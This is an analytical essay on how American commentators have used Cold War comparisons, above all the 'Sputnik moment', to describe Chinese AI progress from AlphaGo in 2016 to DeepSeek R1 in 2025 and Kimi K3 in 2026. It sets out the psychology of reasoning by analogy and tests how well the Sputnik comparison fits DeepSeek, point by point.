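# Cold War comparisons in American talk about Chinese AI, from AlphaGo to DeepSeek

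## How a historical comparison leads to a conclusion about a rival

Since 2016, American officials, executives and journalists have often described Chinese progress in AI in Cold War terms. Most of their comparisons refer to four things from that period.

A *Sputnik moment* is an event that shocks a country into believing that a rival has overtaken it and acting on that belief. The phrase comes from Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The *missile gap* was the false American belief, held from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, many more long-range missiles than the United States. In an *arms race*, two or more rivals build up weapons in response to each other. In Cold War comparisons, the weapons are usually nuclear. The *space race* was the American and Soviet contest for firsts in space, which historians usually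 date from Sputnik to the Moon landing of 1969.

The Sputnik comparison became common again in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that appeared to rival the best American ones. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the comparison within days, as Hetzner reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (2025). A year later, the technology writer M.G. Siegler was still assessing how much of it had been true in *DeepSought*.

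The table shows the two periods side by side. Each column is in chronological order, but entries in the same row do not correspond to each other.

| Cold War | | American and Chinese AI | |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1 | March 2016 | AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
| July 1958 | The United States founds its space agency, NASA | July 2017 | China's government publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
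| November 1960 | John F. Kennedy wins the presidency after campaigning on the missile gap | October 2022 | The United States greatly widens its limits on chip sales to China |
| September 1961 | American intelligence sharply cuts its estimate of Soviet missiles | January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| July 1969 | American astronauts land on the Moon | January 2026 | Siegler looks back on R1 as a Sputnik moment that "sputtered", though still something of a wake-up call |

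### Some terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most generally capable AI models at a given time. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, and several leading companies say they are trying to build it. Training frontier models takes many advanced chips, which is why *export controls* come up so often in this debate. Here the term means American rules, greatly widened in October 2022, that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. DeepSeek's founder has named access to chips as the company's biggest challenge, according to *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI.

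*Race framing* is any description of American and Chinese AI development as a contest that one country wins and the other loses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) quotes a clear example from David Sacks, who advised President Donald Trump on AI and said America "must win the AI race" to remain the world's strongest economy and strongest military. A contest is *zero-sum* when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as in chess. Trade usually isn't zero-sum, and the economist Amar Bhide (2025) likens technology to trade in this respect. Bhide considers it a mistake to treat a breakthrough abroad as a threat to well-being at home, because what matters most is whether businesses and consumers are willing and able to use new research, wherever it comes from.

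Bhide's argument is strongest for a *general-purpose technology*, which, like electricity, has uses across the whole economy and brings most of its benefits through wide adoption. AI appears to be one. According to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars therefore tend to reject "arms race" as a name for AI competition as a whole, though they agree that it could include an arms race in military AI.

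In a *security dilemma*, steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind, so two countries can end up racing even if neither set out to win anything. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) applies the idea to American and Chinese AI, and says it fits even if "arms race" does not. Talk alone might start the cycle. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to race if the story of an AI race takes hold. If so, a bad comparison does more damage than an ordinary factual mistake, because people who act on it can help make it true.

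### From a remembered case to a prediction

Psychologists call the past event in a comparison the *source case* and the present event the *target case*. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) sets out the reasoning in three steps: situation X led to outcome Y, today's situation resembles X, and therefore today's situation will lead to an outcome like Y. The second outcome has not happened yet, so the only support for it is the assumption that the same causes are at work in both cases.

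The process begins when something, often a superficial resemblance, calls the source case to mind. The psychologist Dedre Gentner distinguishes *surface similarity*, in which the people and objects in two cases look alike, from *structural similarity*, in which the relations between them match, especially cause and effect. In an experiment that Gentner describes in *Analogy* (2025), participants read scenarios that shared a structure with popular films such as *Jurassic Park* and were asked for a persuasive analogy. Seventy percent used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when it did not. Experts are better at recalling cases that match only in structure.

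Surface likeness can also sway the advice people give. In *Seeing the past in the present*, a 1981 set of experiments by Thomas Gilovich, 42 political science undergraduates recommended ways to resolve an invented international crisis, and irrelevant resemblances to real historical events influenced their recommendations. The sample was small, but the pattern agrees with the historian Ernest May's finding that American policymakers tended to choose policies that would have avoided the previous generation's mistakes. In the 1930s they chose isolation, which would have kept the United States out of the First World War but failed to prevent the second. May's finding appears in *Strategies for Analytical Judgment*, a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999).

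Some writers deliberately choose which historical case to compare AI with. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets aside other analogies because, it says, they fail to convey AI's grave implications for national security, and it prefers comparisons with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies. It does give structural reasons, arguing that AI, like those technologies, will be integral to a nation's power and could cause mass destruction. But wanting an analogy to stress a danger doesn't show that the analogy fits.

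Once the source case is in mind, the reasoner pairs its parts with parts of the target. Good pairings match parts that play the same role. Gentner and Markman (1997) illustrate this with the proportion 1 : 3 :: 3 : 9, where 1 goes with 3, and 3 goes with 9, because the two halves share a ratio. Pairing the two 3s because they are identical would be wrong. They call a pairing based only on looks, such as a planet and a round ball, a *mere-appearance match*, and it is of little use for prediction.

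The reasoner then assumes that the target shares whatever else belongs to the matched part of the source. This step matters most in politics. Gentner and Markman call these additions *candidate inferences* and stress that they are "only guesses" that need separate checking. The CIA chapter describes the same habit in intelligence work, where analysts fill gaps in their knowledge of the present with what they know about the precedent. A vivid enough precedent can shape their thinking before they begin any careful analysis.

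Columnists who compare Chinese AI to the Cold War seldom test the comparison for differences, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did with one of his own. To explain how the sun could move distant planets, Kepler compared its power to light, which also crosses empty space unseen and acts where it lands. He then asked whether this power could be eclipsed, as light can, decided that it could not, and concluded that the two were different things.

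Government officials can use a historical comparison for much more than forecasting. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam and found that analogies helped them in six ways: to define the situation, judge the stakes, find a response, and estimate whether that response would work, whether it was morally right and what dangers it carried. An adviser who saw Vietnam in 1965 as another Korea had an answer on all six points: the communist North had attacked the South, the stakes reached well beyond one country, American troops could hold the line and were right to do so, and the main danger was provoking China to enter the war. *Another Munich crisis?*, published in The Strategist, points out that reasoning by analogy has the same weaknesses whether the question is where to take a date for dinner or whether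 to invade Iraq.

It is less clear how much a comparison moves ordinary people. Ghilani and colleagues had participants read either that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped to cause the Second World War, or that appeasement at Munich in 1938 had. Participants then read an invented news article describing American policy towards Iran's nuclear programme as either uncompromising or conciliatory, and estimated what Iran would do. The researchers tested whether participants would expect worse when the policy matched the one they had just read about. Results varied across four studies, and the average effect was tiny, at 0.08 of a standard deviation. It rose to 0.24 among people who knew relatively little about the current situation. Few Americans know much about Chinese AI companies, so the larger figure may be the better guide here, although none of the studies concerned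 AI.

*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments with 4,444 American respondents. When a president justified a foreign policy with a historical analogy, the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. Other reasoned justifications worked just as well. The particular danger of a historical analogy is that it brings in other claims that people don't examine.

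### "DeepSeek is Sputnik"

The DeepSeek comparison is a convenient one to take apart, because most of the relevant facts were public within days.

| Part of the story | Sputnik, 1957 | DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Status of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | Soviet Union | China | Matches |
| The surprise | A satellite before the Americans had one | A model close to the American frontier | Matches in part: the Soviet Union was first, DeepSeek was catching up |
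| The reaction | Public alarm | Alarm in the technology industry and a fall in share prices | Matches |
| Who did it | A state programme | A private company with hedge-fund backing | Does not match |
| The military meaning | A rocket that could also carry a warhead | No weapon on display | Filled in |
| The rival's aim | To beat the United States | Not visible in the release of a model | Filled in |
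| The remedy | A crash programme that reached the Moon | A national effort to stay ahead | Filled in |

The first three rows list real similarities that reminded people of Sputnik. In both cases, a rival country did something that many Americans had thought it could not yet do. The later rows contain the conclusions, which lack supporting evidence.

Sputnik came from a state programme, but even Sinofsky and Casado (2025), at Andreessen's own firm, described R1 in *DeepSeek* as the work of a hedge fund. China's government has a national AI plan and can pressure private companies, so the state may matter a good deal to what DeepSeek does next, but that claim needs evidence about DeepSeek itself. The difference from Sputnik does not always count in America's favour. In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, Zakaria accepts the label and argues that the episode was in some ways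 bigger than Sputnik because a private company was behind it, since few people in 1957 thought that the Soviet economy in general was more technologically advanced than the American one.

Sputnik's launch demonstrated a military threat because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead across an ocean. R1's release demonstrated no comparable military capability. DeepSeek published the model under an open licence, which would be an odd way to treat a strategic weapon, and RUSI noted that Western companies already knew many of its techniques and could build on the rest. Chinese forces may well find uses for models like R1, but determining how they use them requires evidence about the Chinese military, which the events of 1957 can't provide.

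The rival's aim is the hardest part of the comparison to observe, and people can easily fill it in with their own assumptions. An American who thinks of AI as a race to be first may assume that leaders in Beijing think so too. This is *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that a rival sees a situation and its stakes as one does. The CIA chapter warns analysts against it and says that when foreign behaviour looks irrational, it is often because the analyst has projected American values onto foreign leaders. *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* (Malik, 2025) argues more bluntly that the Sputnik analogy reveals less about DeepSeek than about American neuroses.

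The Sputnik comparison suggests a remedy because anyone who begins the story already knows how it is supposed to end. In Rampell's *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025), Sputnik's beeps alert a country that is lagging, Washington pays for an expensive crash programme, and Americans land on the Moon and go on to lead science for decades.

### Testing a comparison

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before debating what to do, decision-makers should write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone offers an analogy, they should list its likenesses and differences. Donato's *A Framework for Foresight* (2024) reports May's rule of thumb that a group that could not name at least three of each needed to keep talking. Neustadt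 and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change a presumption.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and the moral similarity helped persuade Kennedy against the strike. They also considered comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade but dropped them as less instructive.

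For DeepSeek, the company's ownership and the open release of R1 would go in the known column. The training cost would go under unclear, since the widely repeated figure of $5.6 million was only alleged. Beijing's direction of the project and its wish to win a race would both go under presumed. The comparison passes May's rule because three likenesses and three differences are easy to find. The rule is a weak test, since differences count even if none of them matters to the conclusion.

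Two questions help test whether a historical comparison supports a conclusion about a rival, whether the comparison is to the missile gap, the arms race or the space race. Do the parts of the two cases play the same roles, as well as look alike? And does the conclusion depend on parts that do not match or that nobody has checked? A comparison may support one conclusion but not another. "Americans had underrated Chinese AI companies" depends only on Americans having been surprised, which they were. "The United States needs a crash programme to beat a Chinese state bent on winning" also requires that China has a state programme, that it wants to win, and that its gain is America's loss. These could all be true, but we would have to study China to find out.

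## The Sputnik comparison, from AlphaGo in 2016 to DeepSeek in 2025

Historians now doubt parts of the popular Sputnik story, especially that the launch surprised the government and that the public panicked so deeply. People often draw on these same parts when they compare China's progress to Sputnik.

### What happened in 1957 and 1958

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 on Friday 4 October 1957. The satellite was an aluminium sphere 22 inches across, weighing 183 pounds, with four aerials and a beeping radio beacon. According to Launius's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, the news reached Washington during a reception at the Soviet embassy. One guest was John Hagen, who ran Vanguard, the American satellite project. Vanguard was late and over budget, and its first satellite would weigh only 3.5 pounds.

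President Dwight Eisenhower's government had expected the Soviet Union to launch a satellite. In 1955 both countries announced plans to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's own journal, traces the warnings that followed. An intelligence estimate of December 1955 concluded that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and another in March 1957 concluded that it could do so by the end of 1957. In June 1957, according to the CIA's introduction to its declassified Sputnik papers, the agency's analysts reported that a launch was imminent. The CIA has an interest in publicising warnings it got right, but the Soviet Union had also made its plans public, and Begley's *The Real Sputnik Story* counts at least 20 Soviet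 announcements since 1951.

The United States could perhaps have launched a satellite first. In 1955 the administration chose the Navy's Vanguard over an Army proposal that used an existing rocket, the Redstone, and would have been ready a year sooner. Eisenhower wanted the satellite to look scientific and not to interfere with missile work. He also wanted to establish that a satellite could cross any country without permission, because American spy satellites would later need to fly over the Soviet Union. Sputnik crossed dozens of borders and nobody protested. According to NASA's history of the period, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, remarked on 8 October that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally".

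Eisenhower couldn't say this in public. On 9 October he told reporters that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air" and that it added nothing to the threat against the United States. He also said no one had ever suggested a race to him, but in May 1955 his special assistant Nelson Rockefeller had written a memo to the staff of the National Security Council calling the first satellite launch a race the country could not afford to lose.

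His reassurances did not work. Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* shows that within 48 hours of the launch, American newspapers were presenting the satellite as proof that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The claim had some basis, since satellites and warheads needed similar rockets and the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile a few weeks before. But Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, went well beyond the evidence when he said that Americans now knew "beyond a doubt" that the Russians had the ultimate weapon. A successful test did not mean the Soviet Union had a force of missiles ready to fire. Secrecy made it harder for officials to answer claims like Russell's, since the public knew very little about America's own missiles.

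Two more events made things worse for Eisenhower. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog, Laika. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* credits the American press's outcry over the first Sputnik with persuading Soviet leaders to go ahead with the second. Then on 6 December the first Vanguard rocket to carry a satellite rose about three feet and exploded in front of reporters whom the White House had invited in the hope of restoring confidence.

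Between those two events, on 25 November, Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on the country's defence and space programmes. The senators found the programmes underfunded and poorly organised, and blamed the president and the Republicans. Launius thinks Johnson was sincerely worried and also saw a political opportunity, since Republicans had spent years accusing Democrats of being weak on communism.

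### How deep the panic went

In his essay for NASA, Launius writes that "hysteria" is the only word that begins to capture the American mood on 5 October. But he later told Wall, in *Sputnik Moments*, that people were not "running around with their hair on fire" and that many found the first satellite exciting. The big story that week was Little Rock, Arkansas, where Eisenhower had sent troops to enforce school desegregation. In Launius's later account, people became seriously worried only after Sputnik 2 and the Vanguard explosion, which is why he speaks of three strikes.

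Reports from the time support the milder view. On the Saturday after the launch, a *Newsweek* reporter in Boston found "massive" public indifference, according to Begley, and some newspapers gave the story a small box on page three. Wilkinson concludes that the media created much of the crisis, and cites readers' letters that defended Eisenhower or criticised the commentators. Letter writers aren't a representative sample, so we can't use the letters to estimate how many Americans were calm, but they show that there was no single national reaction. The alarm seems to have been strongest at first among journalists, defence commentators and politicians, and to have spread over the next two months.

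The damage abroad was quicker and perhaps more real. On 17 October 1957, the United States Information Agency reported in *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* that American prestige had suffered a severe blow, that Soviet propaganda had become more believable and that allies were worried about the military balance.

### What the government did

An Army team put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. In February the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, or ARPA, which later paid for the computer network that grew into the internet. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA on 29 July, and the agency opened on 1 October.

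Supporters of federal money for education had faced strong resistance in the Senate for decades before Sputnik. After the launch, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, a Senate committee clerk named Stewart McClure suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances, and its sponsors put "defense" in the title. The resulting *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, which Eisenhower signed on 2 September, declared a "present emergency" that demanded more educational opportunities.

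The act paid for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages, and it may well have been good policy. But poor schools had little to do with the Soviet Union launching a satellite first. Eisenhower had picked the slower of two rocket programs for reasons that seemed good to him. The alarm over Sputnik gave people a chance to pass a proposal they already had, whether or not it addressed the reason for the American delay.

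### AlphaGo as China's Sputnik

Commentators on the AI rivalry first applied the Sputnik label to AlphaGo's victories at Go, which shocked China. In March 2016 DeepMind's program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul, winning four games out of five. Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago, and many specialists had thought computers were still about a decade away from beating the best players. In May 2017 AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the 19-year-old who led the world rankings, in Wuzhen, China, and won all three games. Chinese authorities kept that match off live television and video sites.

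Two months later, in July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its *New Generation AI Development Plan*. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some areas of AI by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates).

The best-known account of how these events were connected is *AI Superpowers* (2018), by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China. Its first chapter is titled "China's Sputnik Moment". According to Lee, more than 280 million people in China watched the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo's victories set off a national enthusiasm for AI. Lee compared the State Council's plan to President Kennedy's speech calling for a Moon landing. In its July 2017 article on the plan, *The New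 York Times* had already quoted two professors who had advised the Chinese government as saying that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* suggests that historians may come to see AlphaGo as the true Sputnik moment of the technology race. On this view, China's government and technology companies realised then that the United States was leading the next industrial revolution, and companies like DeepSeek are a product of the fear this caused.

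The comparison works fairly well. A foreign rival gave an impressive public demonstration in a field that Chinese people cared about, and a national plan followed. But AlphaGo didn't necessarily cause the plan, since Chinese officials had taken an interest in AI before the match in Seoul. Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, had proposed a state-backed "China Brain" project in March 2015. That July, the State Council included AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy for bringing the internet into the rest of the economy. Four government bodies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, but they were carrying out the 2015 policy.

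American policy papers were another influence on China's AI plan of July 2017. In October 2016 President Barack Obama's White House had published one report on preparing for the future of AI and another on a national strategy for AI research. American observers noticed that the Chinese plan resembled them. Elsa Kania, who studied Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told *The New York Times* in February 2018 that the American documents seemed to have prompted China's strategy.

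AlphaGo probably made AI more urgent to Chinese leaders and easier to promote to everyone else. Kai-Fu Lee's stronger claim, that the game awakened China to AI, leaves out the earlier plans and the American reports. Lee also invested in Chinese AI companies, so he had a commercial reason to describe the country that way.

### The plan becomes an American alarm

The Chinese plan soon alarmed Americans in turn. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, spoke at a conference organised by Kania's think tank. He told the audience that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030, and added that the Chinese government itself had said so. The government had published targets, but Schmidt made them sound like a forecast. He also overstated the target for 2025, which was to lead in only some areas.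 Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018.

American politicians had already used the Sputnik comparison for subjects other than AI. In January 2011 Obama told Congress that "this is our generation's Sputnik moment" while asking for more spending on research, particularly on clean energy. After the Chinese plan appeared, journalists and think tanks applied the phrase to AI.

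By the summer of 2019, the Sputnik comparison was familiar enough for critics to complain about it. That July, around the fiftieth anniversary of the Moon landing, Politico asked whether "another Sputnik moment is around the corner" in AI. The article quoted Kania as saying that the city of Tianjin alone planned to spend $16 billion on AI, far more than the American government was investing. Amy Webb, a business professor at New York University, told Politico that China was outspending, out-researching and outpacing the United States. At the first Democratic presidential debate, Pete Buttigieg, then mayor of South Bend, Indiana, said that China's investment could soon let it "run circles around us" in AI.

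The Intercept attacked the Politico article on two grounds. First, Politico had described the Cold War as a contest between innovators but left out its main innovation, an arsenal that could destroy civilisation at the press of a button. Second, nobody had explained what beating China would mean. A space race can have a finish line if both sides agree on one, such as the Moon, but the people calling for more AI rarely named a goal beyond having more of it than China. The Intercept said that second place in surveillance technology, one of China's strengths, sounded "more than fine".

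American officials wrote reports on AI, Chinese officials drew on them for a national plan, and Americans then cited that plan as evidence that the United States needed its own national effort. This looks like the beginning of a security dilemma, although each government also had ordinary economic reasons for wanting AI.

According to Engelsberg Ideas, the prevailing American view when *AI Superpowers* came out in 2018 was that China was winning, helped by its large amounts of consumer data and its ambitious engineers. A few years later the consensus was that China was behind and unlikely to catch up. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the United States greatly widened its export controls. Someone who had believed Schmidt in 2017 would have expected something like R1 years earlier, but DeepSeek upset the later consensus, which helps to explain why a single model could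 cause so much surprise.

### January 2025

DeepSeek released a strong model called V3 in December 2024, with little public reaction outside the industry. On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, it released R1, a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. R1 roughly matched o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released in 2024, on tests of mathematics and coding. It was also far cheaper to use. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* put its price at 2 percent of o1's, while Engelsberg Ideas described it as 27 times cheaper, or nearly 4 percent of o1's price.

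On 21 January, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and others to spend $500 billion on American data centres.

By Friday 24 January, people in the technology industry were arguing about R1 in public. Marc Andreessen called it one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had ever seen and "a profound gift to the world". In a post the same day, reported by Hetzner, the entrepreneur Neal Khosla accused DeepSeek, without giving evidence, of being a Chinese state operation that had faked its low costs to make American AI unprofitable.

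On Sunday 26 January, Andreessen made the label famous when he posted, "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." Two days earlier he had praised R1, as open source, as a gift to the world. It's hard to see how Americans could have thought of Sputnik that way, so perhaps he meant only that R1 was a great surprise.

DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart over the weekend, and the stock market reacted on Monday 27 January. Shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, fell 17 percent. The company lost about $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in American stock market history. RUSI put the total loss for American technology stocks at $1 trillion. That evening Trump told Republican members of Congress in Florida that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call for our industries", though he also described a cheaper way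 of building AI as a good thing.

Nvidia's shares recovered almost 9 percent on Tuesday. That same week, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned on the Senate floor against falling behind China in AI, using the Sputnik comparison that a venture capitalist had made on social media days earlier.

Investors were the first to react to DeepSeek in 2025, and they mainly feared that companies would need fewer expensive chips. Journalists and politicians had led the alarm over Sputnik in 1957, which was mainly about missiles. Malik suspects that if an American university had created DeepSeek, people would have celebrated it without the "global tumult". That seems right about the politics, but Nvidia might still have lost a good deal of value if a laboratory in California had published the same results, because the bad news for Nvidia was that good AI could be cheap.

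### DeepSeek and Sputnik, part by part

Unlike the Soviet programme, DeepSeek was private, though it was not clearly independent of the government. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had started out using AI to trade shares, to a meeting the day R1 came out. Zakaria noted that outsiders could not be sure whether the government had secretly helped the company. Still, an invitation to meet the premier is weak evidence of state direction, since American technology executives had seats at Trump's inauguration that same day.

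The Soviet Union hid its rocket designs and even the name of its chief designer, Sergei Korolev. DeepSeek, by contrast, published a paper describing its methods, along with R1's *weights*, the numbers set during training that anyone needs to run the model.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on its own rocket, but DeepSeek trained its models on American chips. Most accounts name the H800, a weaker version of Nvidia's best chip that the company designed for sale in China under the 2022 export rules. The Hill's *No, DeepSeek isn’t America’s AI Sputnik moment* instead names a related chip, the A800. According to RUSI, DeepSeek obtained its H800s before the United States stopped their sale to China in October 2023. The United States therefore had some influence over DeepSeek's supplies, but never had any over the Soviet rocket programme.

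DeepSeek's main advance with R1 was in cost. R1 was not the first reasoning model, whereas Sputnik was the first satellite. R1 also had no military counterpart to Sputnik's rocket, which doubled as a missile.

The comparison fits better on advance warning than people usually notice. Sputnik surprised the public in 1957, but officials and specialists had expected it. In 2025, specialists had been able to read about DeepSeek's V3 for a month before the markets fell. The size of both shocks depended partly on how few people had been paying attention.

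### Defenders of the label

Zakaria thinks DeepSeek exposed American hubris. The United States had more money and better chips, which it had tried hard to keep from China, but a private Chinese company caught up anyway, apparently at low cost. Zakaria admits it was unclear how much DeepSeek had really spent and how much it had used American models to train its own.

The Diplomat gives three reasons for accepting the label. The first is that large stocks of chips no longer protect the leading companies, since clever engineering can make up for a shortage of hardware. The second is that China is becoming the world leader in open models. Developers everywhere can build on these models, much as they build apps for Android, which could spread Chinese influence in countries that want cheap advanced AI. The third is that export controls no longer have a "stranglehold" on Chinese progress.

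The second reason has held up best. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models from many companies, were all Chinese. The third reason was weak at the time. DeepSeek had trained on chips it could legally buy, so R1 wasn't evidence of what would happen once Chinese companies had to do without them.

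The first reason counts against the comparison with Sputnik, which was part of a contest between two superpowers. The Diplomat predicts that small companies and "middle powers" will use DeepSeek's published methods to join the competition. If they can, R1 was bad news for anyone hoping to keep a lead, including Chinese companies.

### Critics of the label

RUSI's analysis finds few meaningful parallels between R1 and Sputnik, mainly because China had not overtaken the United States. It describes two ways a real Sputnik moment could happen. In the first, Chinese companies apply cheap AI across the economy so well that China pulls ahead in productivity. American policymakers would realise only slowly that they had chosen the wrong path, so this would lack the suddenness of 1957. In the second, Chinese scientists make a breakthrough with a different kind of AI, such as systems modelled on the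 brain, while American companies concentrate on making existing kinds of model larger. This would be closer to the original Sputnik moment, but R1 was not a breakthrough of this kind.

Malik argues that R1 was no technical advance on existing models. He cites an audit by NewsGuard, which rates news and information sites, in which DeepSeek's chatbot gave false answers 30 percent of the time and no answer 53 percent of the time. The averages for ten leading chatbots were 40 and 22 percent. He thinks the important change was economic, and that DeepSeek showed AI was not the "miraculous" product that Silicon Valley had been selling. Later progress has undercut his scepticism about the technology itself. He dismissed as fantasy the idea that AI was close to matching people across many kinds of work, and by late 2026 AI systems were proving famous theorems and completing software tasks that take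 skilled people a day or more. But his argument about R1 doesn't depend on that scepticism, because a model can copy the most advanced models at a lower price even when those models are improving fast.

Engelsberg Ideas complains instead that Americans keep swinging between exaggerating China's strength and exaggerating its weakness. It cites evidence that R1 did worse in private tests of real-world tasks than on public benchmarks. It argues that Americans should learn from DeepSeek that China's technology industry is mostly private and much livelier than people in the West recognize. Even without the Sputnik comparison, this conclusion is fairly alarming for anyone who hoped that export controls would settle the matter.

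The Hill's article shows how hard it is to give up the comparison. Its author, the economist Sebastien Laye, says in the headline that DeepSeek is not America's Sputnik moment. He argues that DeepSeek had replicated existing models at lower cost and that the United States was not behind as it had been in 1957. Yet he then recommends an "Apollo Program for AI", treats the response to Sputnik as a blueprint, and ends by urging Americans to embrace "this new Sputnik moment". A national programme might still be a good idea, but it needs another justification if the United States was not behind.

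The defenders are right that R1 was a surprise. Many Americans had believed that money and export controls would keep Chinese companies well behind, and R1 showed that this was too simple. The critics are right that R1 didn't put China ahead, although the label usually implies that it did. The United States also didn't respond as it had in 1958. Trump announced Stargate, which looks like a crash programme, five days before Andreessen's post, so it can't have been a response to the alarm.

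### Chinese replies

Chinese state media have generally disliked the Sputnik label. For *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, a column in China Daily, Zhou (2025) asked DeepSeek's own chatbot about it. Its answer described China as having moved from "follower" to "parallel runner", and included advice not to be swayed by labels. Zhou treated this as a synthesis of what people were saying online. It is poor evidence of Chinese opinion, because Chinese rules restrict what the chatbot can say about politics and a differently worded question might have produced a different answer. Zhou was not much bothered by the comparison, which he attributed to the Western media's love of drama rather than to malice. He objected more to export controls, and called attempts to contain China futile.

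By 2026 the tone had hardened. People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) calls the Sputnik label a product of "Cold War mentality" that justifies zero-sum confrontation. It proposes "DeepSeek Moment" as a better name for cheap, open Chinese breakthroughs, and traces the spirit behind them to thousands of years of Chinese thought about harmony. Some of its criticism matches that of Western critics, including the point that Cold War powers kept their best technology secret while DeepSeek published its own. Its appeal to ancient thought is a less convincing explanation of why a hedge fund released a language model. The article's opening list of Chinese achievements also includes hypersonic systems, which do not obviously fit the idea of technology that benefits all humanity.

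Both newspapers speak for the Chinese state, which wants the United States to lift its chip restrictions and would benefit if fewer Americans saw AI as a race. They may still be right about Sputnik, but their articles are better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to believe than of how Chinese leaders see the competition. Kai-Fu Lee had used the same comparison in 2018 to describe a Chinese awakening.

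### From "Sputnik moment" to "DeepSeek moment"

In June 2025 ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next ‘Sputnik Moment’?* asked contributors which Chinese technology would cause the next shock, with quantum computing, nuclear fusion and flying cars among the candidates. For AI models, though, DeepSeek was becoming the usual comparison. In July 2025 the journal *Nature* described Kimi K2, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as "another DeepSeek moment", and China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the description. That November, The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025) covered the same argument about a successor, Kimi K2 Thinking.

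The biggest revival of the comparison came with Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Moonshot said it performed competitively with Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic that was then perhaps the most powerful on public sale. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output *tokens* (the fragments of text a model produces), compared with $50 for Fable 5. Gordon reports that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months.

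The research firm GlobalData found several prominent social media commentators calling K3 an "AI Sputnik moment", according to Compare the Cloud's *Kimi K3's benchmark results spark 'AI Sputnik moment' warnings among technology influencers* (2026). Financial journalists mostly compared it to DeepSeek in 2025 instead. Gordon wrote of a second DeepSeek shock, and Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, reported renewed doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy.

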